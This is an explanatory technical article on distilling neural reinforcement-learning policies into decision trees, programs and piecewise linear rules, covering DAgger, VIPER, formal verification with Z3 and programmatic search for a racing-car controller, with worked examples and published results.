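# Distilling neural policies into symbolic or interpretable policies in reinforcement learning

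## The problem of replacing a neural policy with a symbolic one

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a computer tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. It learns a policy, which is a rule that maps each situation to an action. In most modern systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numerical weights. A neural policy can perform very well, but nobody can tell from its weights what it will do in a situation it has not met, and proofs about its behaviour are hard to obtain. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) found that the neural network verifiers of the time were ineffective when tried on controllers that run without a time limit.

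One response is to use the neural policy as a teacher. An algorithm searches for a student policy that behaves as much like the teacher as possible but belongs to a restricted, explicit family, such as decision trees or short programs. Researchers call this distillation or policy extraction, and they call the student a symbolic policy. A person can read it line by line, and existing software can often determine whether it ever takes a forbidden action. How much the student loses relative to the teacher depends on how their similarity is defined, which requires some terminology.

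### The vocabulary on one task

Balancing a pole on a cart is a standard small exercise in reinforcement learning. The pole is hinged to the cart, and the controller keeps it upright by pushing the cart along a track. Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, specifies the details in *Cart Pole*. The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The two actions are a push to the left and a push to the right, both of fixed force. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps in the current version and 200 in the older one. The arithmetic below uses the older limit, T = 200.

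The return is the total reward over an episode, which here is the number of steps the episode lasts. (Many papers discount it by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1, so that nearer rewards count for more.) The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return of taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. The value V(s) is the expected return when the policy also picks the first action. Suppose that 150 steps remain and the pole leans so far to the right that only a push to the right will keep it from falling. For a policy that balances well from there on, Q is 150 for the push to the right and 1 for the push to the left.

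The last concept is the state distribution, which is how often each state occurs when a given policy is in control. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) defines it as the probability of each state at each time step, averaged over the T steps. A policy that balances the pole well keeps it almost upright nearly all the time, while a clumsy policy spends a fair share of its time with the pole at 8 or 10 degrees. This difference in state distribution causes most of the trouble in distillation.

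### What a symbolic policy looks like

A policy class is the set of all policies that a chosen form allows. Four forms recur in the literature.

In a decision tree, each inner node compares one feature of the state with a cut-off value and each leaf holds an action, as *MAVIPER* (2022), a paper on trees for several agents at once, describes it. A small tree for the cart, with cut-offs made up for illustration, fits on two lines:

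```
if angle > 0:  push right if angular velocity > -0.5, else left
else:          push right if angular velocity >  0.5, else left
```

Programs can do more: they can combine arithmetic with conditions and look back at earlier observations. Usually a sketch, a program template with blanks, limits which programs the search may consider. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a policy for the accelerator of a simulated racing car that comes down to this:

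```
if -0.001 < track position < 0.001:  PID(engine speed, target 0.44)
else:                                PID(engine speed, target 0.40)
```

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller is a standard controller that computes a weighted sum of the present error, the sum of recent errors, and the latest change in the error. Even a reader who has never seen the car can tell that the program aims for a higher engine speed near the middle of the track.

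Piecewise linear rules divide the state space into regions and apply one linear formula in each. In the simplest case there is a single region. Zhu and colleagues give an example for an inverted pendulum, a relative of the cart and pole in which the action is a force of any size:

```
def P(angle, velocity):
    return -12.05 * angle - 5.87 * velocity
```

If the pendulum leans right and is moving right, both terms are negative and the program pushes hard to the left.

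A finite-state machine adds memory. In the variety known as a Moore machine, each of a finite number of memory states carries an action, and a table gives the next memory state for every observation. For the cart, again as an illustration:

```
state L (push left):   go to R if the pole leans right, else stay
state R (push right):  go to L if the pole leans left, else stay
```

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) extracts finite-state machines from neural policies with memory. For the Atari game Pong, the extracted machine plays perfectly with 3 memory states and 10 distinct observations. Its transition table is symbolic, but the policy is still partly opaque because a neural network turns the raw screen image into one of the ten observations.

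### Projection

Write f for the neural policy and Π for the symbolic class. The student is then the member of Π at the smallest distance from f:

```
student = argmin over π in Π of D(π, f)

D(π, f) = average of ℓ( π(s), f(s) ) over states s drawn from d
```

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) calls this step a projection, by analogy with projecting a point onto a plane by finding the nearest point on it. With squared distance, the analogy is close to literal. In practice, the search finds only an approximate minimum, because it works from a finite sample of runs and the space of trees or programs has no gradient to follow.

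Distillation minimises a program's distance to the teacher, even though the aim is a high return. Verma and colleagues (2018) explain that the distance is easier to search on because it compares single actions, whereas the return sums up consequences over a long stretch of time and changes irregularly as one edits the program.

The formula leaves open the class Π, the distance ℓ between two actions, and the distribution d of states. Π has to be large enough to contain a policy close to the teacher, but small enough that it can be searched and its policies can be read. A natural ℓ counts mismatches when the task has a few discrete actions, and measures the size of the difference when actions are continuous. Zhu and colleagues square that difference and add a large penalty for every unsafe state the program reaches. Other distances weight each mistake by how much it hurts performance. The choice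 of ℓ can change which policy is nearest to the teacher, and a poor choice of d can make the student perform very badly.

### Why copying the teacher is not enough

The easiest choice of d is the teacher's own state distribution. This choice gives behaviour cloning, which runs the teacher, records each state and the action taken, and fits the student to these records by supervised learning.

On the cart, a good teacher's thousands of records all show a nearly upright pole. If the student makes a small mistake and the pole tips to 5 degrees, nothing in the training data constrains what it does next. It may well err again and move still further from the data. Verma and colleagues met the same problem with the racing car. A candidate program may steer into a wall, but the neural driver never does, so its laps don't show what to do when the car is about to hit one.

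Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get. Let each step carry a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total over T steps. On the cart the cost can be 1 for every step lost after a failure, so that J is 200 minus the return. If the student's action differs from the teacher's with probability ε, averaged over the teacher's states, then

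```
J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T² ε
```

The T² factor arises because the student can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and may then incur the maximum loss on every remaining step, of which there are up to T.

Suppose instead that ε is the error on the states the student itself reaches. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right afterwards. Then

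```
J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + u T ε
```

Ross and colleagues prove the bound by considering a sequence of policies in which the student controls the first t steps and the teacher controls the rest. Consecutive policies differ at only one step, where they choose different actions with probability ε on average, and a different action reduces the expected return by at most u. Summing the differences over all T steps gives the bound.

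With T = 200, ε = 0.001 and u = 1, the first bound allows an extra cost of 200 × 200 × 0.001 = 40, equal to a fifth of the episode's length. The second allows 1 × 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. A tighter proof would not remove the quadratic growth. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes, which gives about 18 at these values of T and ε.

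However, u = 1 is optimistic. It holds when the teacher can recover quickly from whatever the student has done. On the cart, a badly timed push drops the pole and loses all later reward, so u grows in proportion to T, as Bastani and colleagues point out. With u = 200, the second bound is 40 again.

### DAgger, step by step

The second bound helps only if there is a way to make the error small on the student's own states, and those states are unknown until the student exists. Ross and colleagues get around the circle by iterating. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

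1. Run the teacher and record the states it visits, each with the teacher's action.
2. Fit a student to these records.
3. Run the student and note the states it reaches, including the bad ones.
4. Query the teacher for its action in each of those states, and add the pairs to the records without discarding the old ones.
5. Fit a new student to all the records so far, and return to step 3.
6. After N rounds, keep the student that did best in validation.

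After one round on the cart, the data include states with the pole at 5 and 8 degrees, each labeled with the push that would have kept the pole from falling. Step 4 is laborious when the expert is a person, but a neural teacher can label any number of states. DAgger therefore suits distillation well, provided there is a simulator in which the early students can fail harmlessly.

DAgger's guarantee is the uTε bound plus a constant that does not grow with T, where ε is now the error of the best policy in the class on all the states collected. That constant could easily exceed 0.2, so comparing 40 with 0.2 shows more about how the two bounds grow than about how much a given student will lose. The proof also requires a loss function that is convex in the student's parameters. The loss for decision trees is not convex, so Bastani and colleagues treat their use of the scheme on trees as a heuristic.

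Later theory has complicated the case against plain copying. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) train the student with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the teacher's action. They proved that if the teacher is deterministic and the student uses the same parameters at every time step, the student's shortfall in return relative to the teacher grows only linearly with the horizon. They also proved that no interactive method can improve on this across all policy classes. Their main analysis assumes that the student's class contains the teacher. A tree with a few dozen nodes will almost never reproduce a neural network exactly, so symbolic distillation usually violates this assumption.

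*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the student's policy class does not contain the teacher's policy. It divides the student's shortfall into error from imperfect search, error from limited data, and misspecification error, which neither a better algorithm nor more computation can remove. Such a student has to make mistakes somewhere, and it has to act in the environment to find out which ones seriously hurt its performance.

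The problem is worse when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs control problems in which a smooth, deterministic student's error grows exponentially with the horizon, even though the system damps disturbances by itself. The result covers every algorithm that learns only from the teacher's recorded runs, without knowing the system's dynamics. A linear rule like the pendulum program is smooth and deterministic, so it can fail this way, unlike a tree, whose actions jump abruptly. The theorem does not cover methods such as DAgger, which run the student and query the teacher.

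Experimental results also favour interaction. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distilled neural policies into roughly 40,000 students, including linear rules, trees and small networks. Behaviour cloning produced worse students than DAgger on classic control tasks and simulated robots.

### Disagreement and loss are different things

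Two quantities are easy to confuse here. Action disagreement is how often, or by how much, student and teacher choose different actions in the same states. The distillation gap is the return lost when the student replaces the teacher. Projection usually minimises some form of the former, while a user of the policy mostly cares about the latter. An identity that Bastani and colleagues prove connects the two:

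```
gap = T × average over the student's states of [ V(s) - Q(s, student's action) ]
```

Here V and Q are the teacher's value functions. Each disagreement between student and teacher is weighted by the return it loses. In cart-pole, a wrong push while the pole is upright loses almost no return, because the teacher's next push would correct it, but a wrong push at 11 degrees may lose the reward from the rest of the episode. The loss can also be negative where the teacher's own action was poor, so a student can outperform its teacher.

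Bastani and colleagues also built a small example in which an algorithm that counts mismatches with the teacher would select the student with the lower return. The teacher earns a return of T. The fraction of visited states in which the first student differs from the teacher shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but that student earns nothing. The second student differs in a constant fraction of its states and earns T − α, where α is less than 1.

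In practice, the size of the gap varies with the task. In experiments by Kohler and colleagues, students almost always matched their teachers on classic control, but on simulated robots and Atari games they fell short on average, even with the best imitation method for each.

### Uses in safety

A symbolic student can be used in several ways that the network cannot. Its properties can be proved; for example, Bastani and colleagues distilled a network into a decision tree for a simplified Pong and proved that the tree never loses. It can also guard the network at runtime. A proof about the program does not carry over to the network it imitates, so Zhu and colleagues leave the network in control and use the verified program as a shield, which takes over when a proposed action would leave the proven safe region. Symbolic policies can keep training safe too. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning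 with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) does this by projecting the policy back onto a verifiable symbolic class after each round of neural updates. Finally, people can read a symbolic policy to find faults in the network. From the machines they extracted, Koul and colleagues discovered that in some Atari games the network made no meaningful use of the screen and was in effect playing back a fixed sequence of moves.

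## Decision trees for Pong and cart-pole, with mistakes weighted by their cost

Bastani and colleagues used the identity for the distillation gap to develop a training method for decision trees called VIPER (Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction). Plain DAgger treats all disagreements with the teacher alike, and they found that its trees were much larger than necessary. A neural teacher can often estimate the return from each action as well as choose the right one, and VIPER uses these estimates to make the tree accurate in states where a mistake would greatly reduce the return.

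### The loss and why it adds up to the gap

Let V_t and Q_t be the teacher's value function and Q-function at time t. Then Q_t(s, a) is the reward R(s) plus the average of V_{t+1} over the possible next states. The loss of a student π in state s is

```
ℓ_t(s, π) = V_t(s) - Q_t(s, π(s))
```

To see why this is the right quantity, follow the student through an episode that visits s_0, s_1 and so on, and add up the losses. On average over the randomness of the environment,

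```
sum of losses =   V_0(s_0)      - R(s_0)      - V_1(s_1)
                + V_1(s_1)      - R(s_1)      - V_2(s_2)
                + ...
                + V_T-1(s_T-1)  - R(s_T-1)    - V_T(s_T)

              =   V_0(s_0) - [ R(s_0) + R(s_1) + ... + R(s_T-1) ]
```

Each V in the right-hand column cancels the V that starts the next line, and V_T is zero because the episode is over. This leaves the teacher's return minus the student's, which is the distillation gap. The sum has T terms, so the gap equals T times the average loss.

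In the earlier example of the leaning pole with 150 steps to go, the correct push is worth 150 and the wrong one 1. Suppose the student's first 50 pushes have zero loss and it then pushes the wrong way. Its loss is 149 at that step and 0 at every other. The student earns 51 where the teacher would have earned 200, a difference of 149, which equals the student's total loss.

V and Q are the teacher's value functions, so they stay fixed while the student changes. The sum is over states the student visits, so the method still has to run the student, as DAgger does.

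### A chain on which counting mistakes misleads

Bastani and colleagues use a row of states, with the start in the middle, to show how a mismatch count can mislead. The version below has 19 states and a time limit of T = 30.

```
s-9 -- s-8 -- s-7 -- ... -- s0 -- ... -- s7 -- s8 -- s9
        |                                        reward 29.5
       goal
     reward 30
```

The actions are left, right and down. Down leads to the goal from s-8 and ends the episode with no reward from any other state. The episode also ends after s-9, s9 or the goal. The teacher walks left to s-8 and then goes down, for a return of 30. The policy class contains only two students, one that always goes left and one that always goes right.

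| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that differ from the teacher's | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Return (teacher: 30) | 0 | 29.5 |
| Sum of V − Q | 30 | 0.5 |

The student that always goes left copies the teacher until s-8, then moves past the goal and earns nothing. The other student goes the wrong way from the first step, but its mistakes up to s8 lose no return, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the goal in time. Only the step from s8 to s9 is irreversible, and it lowers the teacher's achievable return by 0.5. An algorithm that counts mismatches picks the first student, while one that sums V − Q picks the second. Lengthening the chain makes this contrast arbitrarily large.

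### From the loss to an algorithm

DAgger's guarantee requires a convex loss, and V − Q is not convex in general. Bastani and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper bound. Whenever the student differs from the teacher, they charge it for the worst action available in that state, whichever action it took:

```
weight(s) = V(s) - min over a of Q(s, a)

bound     = weight(s) × (1 if the actions differ, 0 if they agree)
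```

Replacing the zero-or-one term with a convex upper bound, such as the hinge loss, makes the whole expression convex. Q-DAgger is DAgger with this loss.

With two actions, the bound equals the exact loss from a mistake, provided that the teacher picks the better action, because the worst action is then the only alternative. With three, the bound can be much larger than the exact loss, as it is in the chain. In every state from s-8 to s8, some action ends the episode with no reward, so the weight is 30 in all of them. The weighted count is therefore 30 times the plain count, and minimizing it still selects the student that always goes left. The proof that the better student has the lower loss holds for the exact loss V − Q, but not for the weights that the algorithm uses.

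For Q-DAgger, Bastani and colleagues prove that

```
J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T ε + a constant
```

where J is, as before, the total cost, and ε is now the weighted training loss of the best policy in the class. (The "constant" hides logarithmic factors.) DAgger's bound has uTε in the same place, with the worst possible damage u multiplying every mistake. Suppose that a cart-pole student disagrees with its teacher in 1% of states, but only where a wrong push costs at most 1. With T = 200 and u = 200, DAgger's term is 200 × 200 × 0.01 = 400, twice the highest possible return, so the bound is empty. The weighted term is 200 × 0.01 × 1 = 2.

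The theorem requires a number of rounds proportional to T² times the square of the largest weight. On cart-pole that is on the order of 200² × 200², or 1.6 billion rounds, whereas the Pong experiments used 80. The theorem also does not cover VIPER, a heuristic version of Q-DAgger, because the loss for trees isn't convex. A reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues asked how the heuristics affect the theoretical result, and the published version does not resolve the question.

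Like DAgger, VIPER runs the latest student, labels the states it reaches with the teacher's actions, adds them to the data, and finally keeps the student that did best in validation. What it changes is the fitting in each round:

1. Draw a new training set from all the data so far, picking each labeled state with probability proportional to weight(s).
2. Fit a tree to this training set with CART, the standard algorithm for decision trees, which grows a tree from the root by choosing one split at a time.

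A state where a mistake reduces the return by 149 enters the training set 149 times as often as one where a mistake reduces it by 1. In expectation, this is equivalent to weighting the loss, and CART needs no change. The weights do not depend on how much time is left in the episode, because Bastani and colleagues assume that the teacher and its Q-function do not vary with time, which they consider typical in practice.

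Some teachers, such as networks trained with policy-gradient methods, output a probability for each action and have no Q-function. For these, VIPER substitutes the logarithm of the probability, Q(s, a) = log π(s, a). This follows maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where better actions receive exponentially higher probabilities. If the network gives the two pushes probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the difference in Q is log 99, or about 4.6. At 0.55 and 0.45 it is about 0.2, so the first state gets 23 times the weight. This works to the extent that the network is confident where a mistake would do serious harm, which training does not guarantee. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses a similar substitute, the margin between the network's scores for its two highest-scoring actions. This margin is identical to VIPER's when there are two actions, but with more it measures the distance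 to the second-best action instead of the worst. The paper cautions that its baseline is not a literal reproduction of VIPER.

VIPER also needs a simulator and a teacher that can answer queries throughout. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, apply the same idea to a fixed set of recordings. Their motivating case is financial trading, where the decision to buy hardly matters at most moments and a few large price movements decide the profit. A simple student can't copy everything, so it should copy the teacher during those movements. Their loss averages Q − V over the teacher's states. Because the student visits different states, this average no longer equals the lost return, and their bound on that loss needs a second term that penalises any difference between the two policies. The term's coefficient is γ / 2(1 − γ)³, or about 495,000 at γ = 0.99, when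 the highest possible return is 100. If both policies are deterministic, a disagreement in a single state makes the penalty thousands of times larger than any return. The bound is therefore more useful for designing a loss function than as a guarantee. Dispoto and colleagues found that linear students trained this way can outperform behaviour cloning, particularly in trading.

### How large the trees are

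For Atari Pong the teacher was a deep Q-network, a neural network that reads the screen and estimates Q for each action. It won every one of the 21 points per game. The tree can't work from pixels, so Bastani and colleagues gave it seven numbers extracted from the image, which describe the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's motion. With 80 rounds of 10 episodes each, VIPER found a tree of 769 nodes that also won every point. The smallest trees that reached a given return were:

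| Return in Pong (maximum 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER concentrates on critical states. But the comparison covers only one game, and later results suggest that the benefit depends on the task. In the large comparison by Kohler and colleagues, Q-DAgger did best on Atari games with object-based inputs, while plain DAgger did best on simulated robots. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a successor called MoËT, which combines several trees, earns higher return than VIPER and agrees more closely with the teacher.

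On cart-pole, a tree with three nodes (one test and two leaves) achieved the maximum return of 200. Fitted Q-iteration, an older method that trains a tree without a neural teacher, reached 104.3 after 200,000 episodes.

The policy for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with continuous actions, was much harder to compress. The tree earned a reward of 4,014, about 4% less than the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes. A tree of that size is too large for a person to read, though software may still be able to analyse it.

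### Proofs about trees

Each test in the tree restricts one feature, so the states that reach a given leaf form a box. Proving something about the tree therefore reduces to solving problems about boxes and linear inequalities, for which good solvers exist.

The simplest property Bastani and colleagues checked is robustness. A policy is ε-robust at a state if it keeps choosing the same action when every feature changes by at most ε. In a tree, each leaf covers a box of states. For each leaf with a different action, a small linear program computes the distance from the state to that box, and the shortest distance gives ε. On the 769-node Pong tree, this took under 3 seconds for each of five random states, and ε was between 0.5 and 2.8. The DAgger tree with the same return took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

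For comparison, they trained a neural policy on the same seven numbers and analysed it with Reluplex, a leading verifier for neural networks at the time. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and was still running after an hour on the fifth. Its task was also easier, since it located ε only to within 0.1, while the tree method located it to within 0.00001.

The main advantage of robustness is that it can be checked without knowing how the environment works, but a robust action can still be a bad one. Proving that a policy never fails requires a model of the environment, and none was available for Atari Pong. One reviewer of the paper by Bastani and colleagues objected that real-world tasks typically lack a full model too. Bastani and colleagues maintain in the paper that engineers do have models of most robots.

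#### The toy version of Pong

Bastani and colleagues therefore wrote a simplified Pong. A ball bounces without friction in a box 30 wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The player loses if the ball gets past the paddle. The neural teacher achieved the maximum return of 250 in all test games, and so did the 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it.

Checking 40 steps from every possible start is enough to prove that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. The check shows that a ball that starts in the upper half always returns there. The ball's vertical speed is assumed to be at least 1, so the round trip takes at most 40 steps, and the same argument then applies to the next one.

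To verify the tree, Bastani and colleagues used Z3, an SMT solver, which is software that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Linear inequalities can describe every step because the ball moves linearly between bounces and the tree picks a fixed action in each box of the state space. They used Z3 to search for a starting state from which the ball does not come back. The solver either returns such a state as a counterexample or proves that none exists, which means the tree is correct.

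Z3 found that the tree's paddle can swing back and forth and miss the ball when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The tree had played fifty test games flawlessly without showing this fault. The original network did not lose from that start, so the distillation had introduced the fault. It is unknown whether the network has faults of its own, because nobody could run the same check on it.

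Bastani and colleagues made two alternative repairs. In the first, they located the region where the tree took a clearly bad action and added a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there. In the second, they left the tree alone and made the paddle one unit longer. After either repair, Z3 proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses. A reviewer had asked why anyone would change the paddle rather than the policy. With a real machine, changing the hardware might sometimes be cheaper, but it alters the problem to suit the solution. The first repair better shows the advantage of a tree, because a person could find the faulty region and fix it without retraining anything.

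#### Keeping the pole up

The cart-pole proof is weaker than the Pong proof. The controller had to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole upright, and the property to prove was that the pole never tips beyond a given angle. Cart-pole has no equivalent of Pong's returning ball, so Bastani and colleagues checked only the first 10 of the 200 steps. They also replaced the true equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. Z3 finished the proof in 1.5 seconds.

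*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) went further by running a verifier on new VIPER trees for the standard cart-pole task, where the cart must also stay on the track. The verifier starts with the box of all starting states, cuts it along the tree's splits, moves each piece forward one step, and repeats. Because it rounds every box outwards, a "safe" verdict is a proof, but the verifier may also label a safe tree "unsafe".

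König and colleagues trained 21 trees with between 2 and 128 leaves and looked most closely at the three with the highest return. All three passed the 10-step test. None of the 21 could be proven safe for 200 steps, and false alarms are not the main explanation, because they found actual episodes in which 20 of the trees fail before step 200. Some of those 20 were poor policies anyway. A more worrying case is a tree with near-perfect return that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts, since a test of 1,000 episodes would have had only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing a failure. The result does not refute the 2018 proof, which covered different trees and a somewhat different property, but it shows that 10 safe steps are weak evidence that a tree will stay safe for 200.

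Bastani and colleagues had named automatic repair as a direction for future work, and *VESPA* attempts it. On cart-pole, the method traces each violation back 10 steps and starts half of the further training episodes from those states. For trees trained directly by reinforcement learning, this raised the average number of provably safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, though the verifier usually ran out of memory before it could check more steps. The average return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On mountain car, a task with only two state variables, 53 of 60 runs produced a proof that the car reaches its goal within 200 steps from every starting state.

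#### Stability

Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove that their cart-pole controller is stable, meaning that the system settles at the upright position instead of just avoiding a fall. Neither the tree nor the network it came from was stable. The reward counts every step on which the pole is up, so a policy that keeps the pole wobbling forever still gets the full reward of 200.

Matching the teacher more closely could not have fixed this, because the teacher itself lacked the property. They switched to an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical control method that computes its actions from a model of the system and guarantees stability near the upright position. They then extracted a three-node tree with a linear formula in each leaf from this new teacher.

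The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. If such a function exists on a region, every path that starts inside one of its level sets in that region ends at the goal. An optimisation program took 3.9 seconds to find one that covers at least all states in which each of the four variables is within 0.03 of zero. After more than 10 minutes, a method that enumerates states one by one had covered a region 10¹⁵ times smaller.

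This proof also uses a degree-5 polynomial approximation of the dynamics. It covers only the leaf that contains the upright position, so in effect it certifies a single linear rule. The cart-pole runs start with each variable within 0.05 of zero, and the box where every variable is within 0.03 of zero fills about 13% of that starting region.

### Regions with a linear rule each

The half-cheetah tree probably grew to 9,757 nodes partly because ordinary leaves hold constants, and imitating a smoothly varying action takes many constants. Several recent methods put a linear formula in each region instead. *ORCAID* (2026) does this in trees whose tests combine several features. On tasks up to the size of the half-cheetah, it was typically more interpretable at comparable performance than a standard tree that the paper describes as VIPER without the Q-values.

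Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, do without a tree. They place a number of points in the state space, and every state belongs to the nearest point. This divides the space into what geometers call Voronoi cells, and each cell has its own linear rule. For mountain car, where a weak engine has to get a car out of a valley, one run found three cells (x is the position, v the velocity and F the force, between −1 and 1):

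```
nearest to (-0.880, 0.002):  F = -8.972x + 30.034v - 6.660
nearest to (-0.573, 0.000):  F = -1.846x + 39.945v - 1.567
nearest to (-0.175, 0.044):  F = 1
```

When the car is at rest near the valley floor, at x = −0.573, the second rule gives a force of −0.51, so the car backs up the left slope. Once it rolls right at a speed of 0.02, the velocity term adds 0.8 to the force, and the same rule pushes the car to the right. On the right slope, the third rule applies full power. A reader can see from these three lines that the policy uses the familiar solution of swinging to gain momentum.

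The algorithm starts with a single cell and a recording of 100 episodes by the teacher. The teacher here comes from TD3, a training method for continuous actions that produces a critic, a second network that estimates Q, alongside the policy. Each round has two parts:

1. In every cell, fit the linear rule to the teacher's recorded actions.
2. In every cell, take the states beyond a minimum distance from the central point and let the critic estimate Q for the action that the rule would choose. Keep the states with the lowest values, group them into clusters, and make the centres of the clusters into new points.

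The critic therefore determines where new cells go, while the rules still minimise plain action disagreement. VIPER's weights play a similar role, but VIPER compares Q with what the teacher could achieve in the same state, whereas this method uses Q alone. A lander about to crash has a low Q whatever it does, so the method may add cells in hopeless states where the rule already copies the teacher perfectly.

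Deproost and colleagues tested the critic's contribution by comparing it with random placement of new points, over 20 runs per task:

| Task | Teacher's return | Return, critic | Return, random | Cells, critic | Cells, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
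| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The critic mainly helps by reducing the number of cells to between a third and a little over half of what the method needs without it. Returns with the critic are about the same or slightly lower on the first three tasks and higher on the walker, where both versions still earn far less than the teacher. The drift that DAgger was designed to correct may be part of the cause, since the method learns only from the teacher's recorded episodes and never runs the student during training, but the experiment does not isolate this effect.

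The experiment also includes no tree students, so it cannot show whether Voronoi cells are better or worse than trees. In principle trees are easier to read, because each border is a test that one can read, whereas the border of a Voronoi cell depends on all the neighbouring points. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025) raised this problem themselves in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, which describes an earlier version that placed cells by action error alone. They suggested borders along the axes of the state space, as in a tree, and warned that "nearest" loses much of its meaning when a state has many dimensions.

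*Hierarchical Support Vector State Partitioning for Distilling Black Box Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Deproost, Asadi and Nowé, 2026), from the same group, is the closest thing to a comparison with trees. The method fits one linear rule to all the data and uses the critic to mark the states where the rule does badly. A straight cut then separates those states from the rest, and the procedure repeats on the bad side. The result is a lopsided tree with slanted splits. To mark states, the method compares Q with V, as VIPER does, but uses their ratio instead of their difference. When values are negative, the ratio can make a bad action look excellent. For example, it is 2 when V = −10 and Q = −20. On lunar lander, ten linear rules earned an average of 166.3, against 154.8 for the 56 or so Voronoi cells and 161.8 for the teacher. The returns of individual runs varied by 25 to 31 points around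 the two student averages, so the difference in return could be chance, but the reduction from about 56 rules to ten is much too large to be.

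## Searching for the nearest program to a neural racing driver

VIPER's trees and the linear rules in Voronoi cells choose an action from the current state alone. Driving a car takes some memory, because good use of the accelerator depends on both how fast the engine is turning and whether it is speeding up. Verma and colleagues (2018) therefore searched for programs that can use earlier sensor readings. Their method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), uses a trained neural driver to guide a search through programs whose general structure a person has specified.

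They tested it in TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator. In its practice mode, which leaves out race strategy such as pit stops, a driver receives 29 sensor readings at every step and sets the accelerator and steering. The teacher was a network trained with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions.

### A language and a sketch

A program's input is a history, which holds one sequence of past readings for each sensor. The policy language has numbers, variables and ordinary operators, plus two functions that work on sequences. `peek(h, -1)` returns the latest reading in the sequence h, and `peek(h, -2)` returns the one before it. `fold(+, h)` sums the sequence, but in the TORCS experiments it covers only the last five readings.

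Even this small language contains far too many programs to search, so a sketch narrows it down. The one for TORCS is a short grammar, given here in plain notation:

```
P = target - latest reading
I = sum of the last five values of (target - reading)
D = previous reading - latest reading
C = c1 * P + c2 * I + c3 * D
B = a linear inequality in the latest sensor readings,
    or several of them joined by "and" or "or"
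E = C,   or:  if B then E else E
```

C is a PID controller. Its proportional term P makes it accelerate more the further the engine speed is below its target. The integral term I lets it respond to a small error that persists. The derivative term D is negative when the engine is already speeding up, so the controller eases off before the engine speed reaches the target.

E is the whole program, which is either one controller or a set of conditions that switch between several. A person who writes this sketch knows that switching between PID controllers is a good way to drive, but not which constants to use or when to switch. The search finds the constants and the switching conditions. The person therefore supplies a good part of the solution and most of what makes the result readable.

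### The accelerator program, line by line

NDPS found this accelerator program on Aalborg, the harder of its two training tracks:

```
if -0.001 < track position < 0.001:  target = 0.44
else:                                target = 0.40

acceleration =  3.97 * (target - latest engine speed)
             +  0.01 * (sum of the last five values of target - engine speed)
             + 48.79 * (previous engine speed - latest engine speed)
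```

Track position is 0 on the centre line and 1 or −1 at the edges. The condition therefore holds only in a strip one thousandth as wide as the track, or 1 centimetre on a track 10 metres wide. Inside this strip, the higher target adds about 0.16 to the acceleration. Reading the program as "faster near the middle" is correct, but the car will usually be outside such a narrow strip.

Suppose the car is outside the strip and the engine speed, on a scale from 0 to 1, has been at 0.42 for five steps. The proportional term is 3.97 × (−0.02), or about −0.08, and the integral term is a negligible −0.001. If the engine speed had instead just risen to 0.42 from 0.415, the derivative term would add −0.24, three times the proportional term, so the program mainly resists sudden changes in engine speed.

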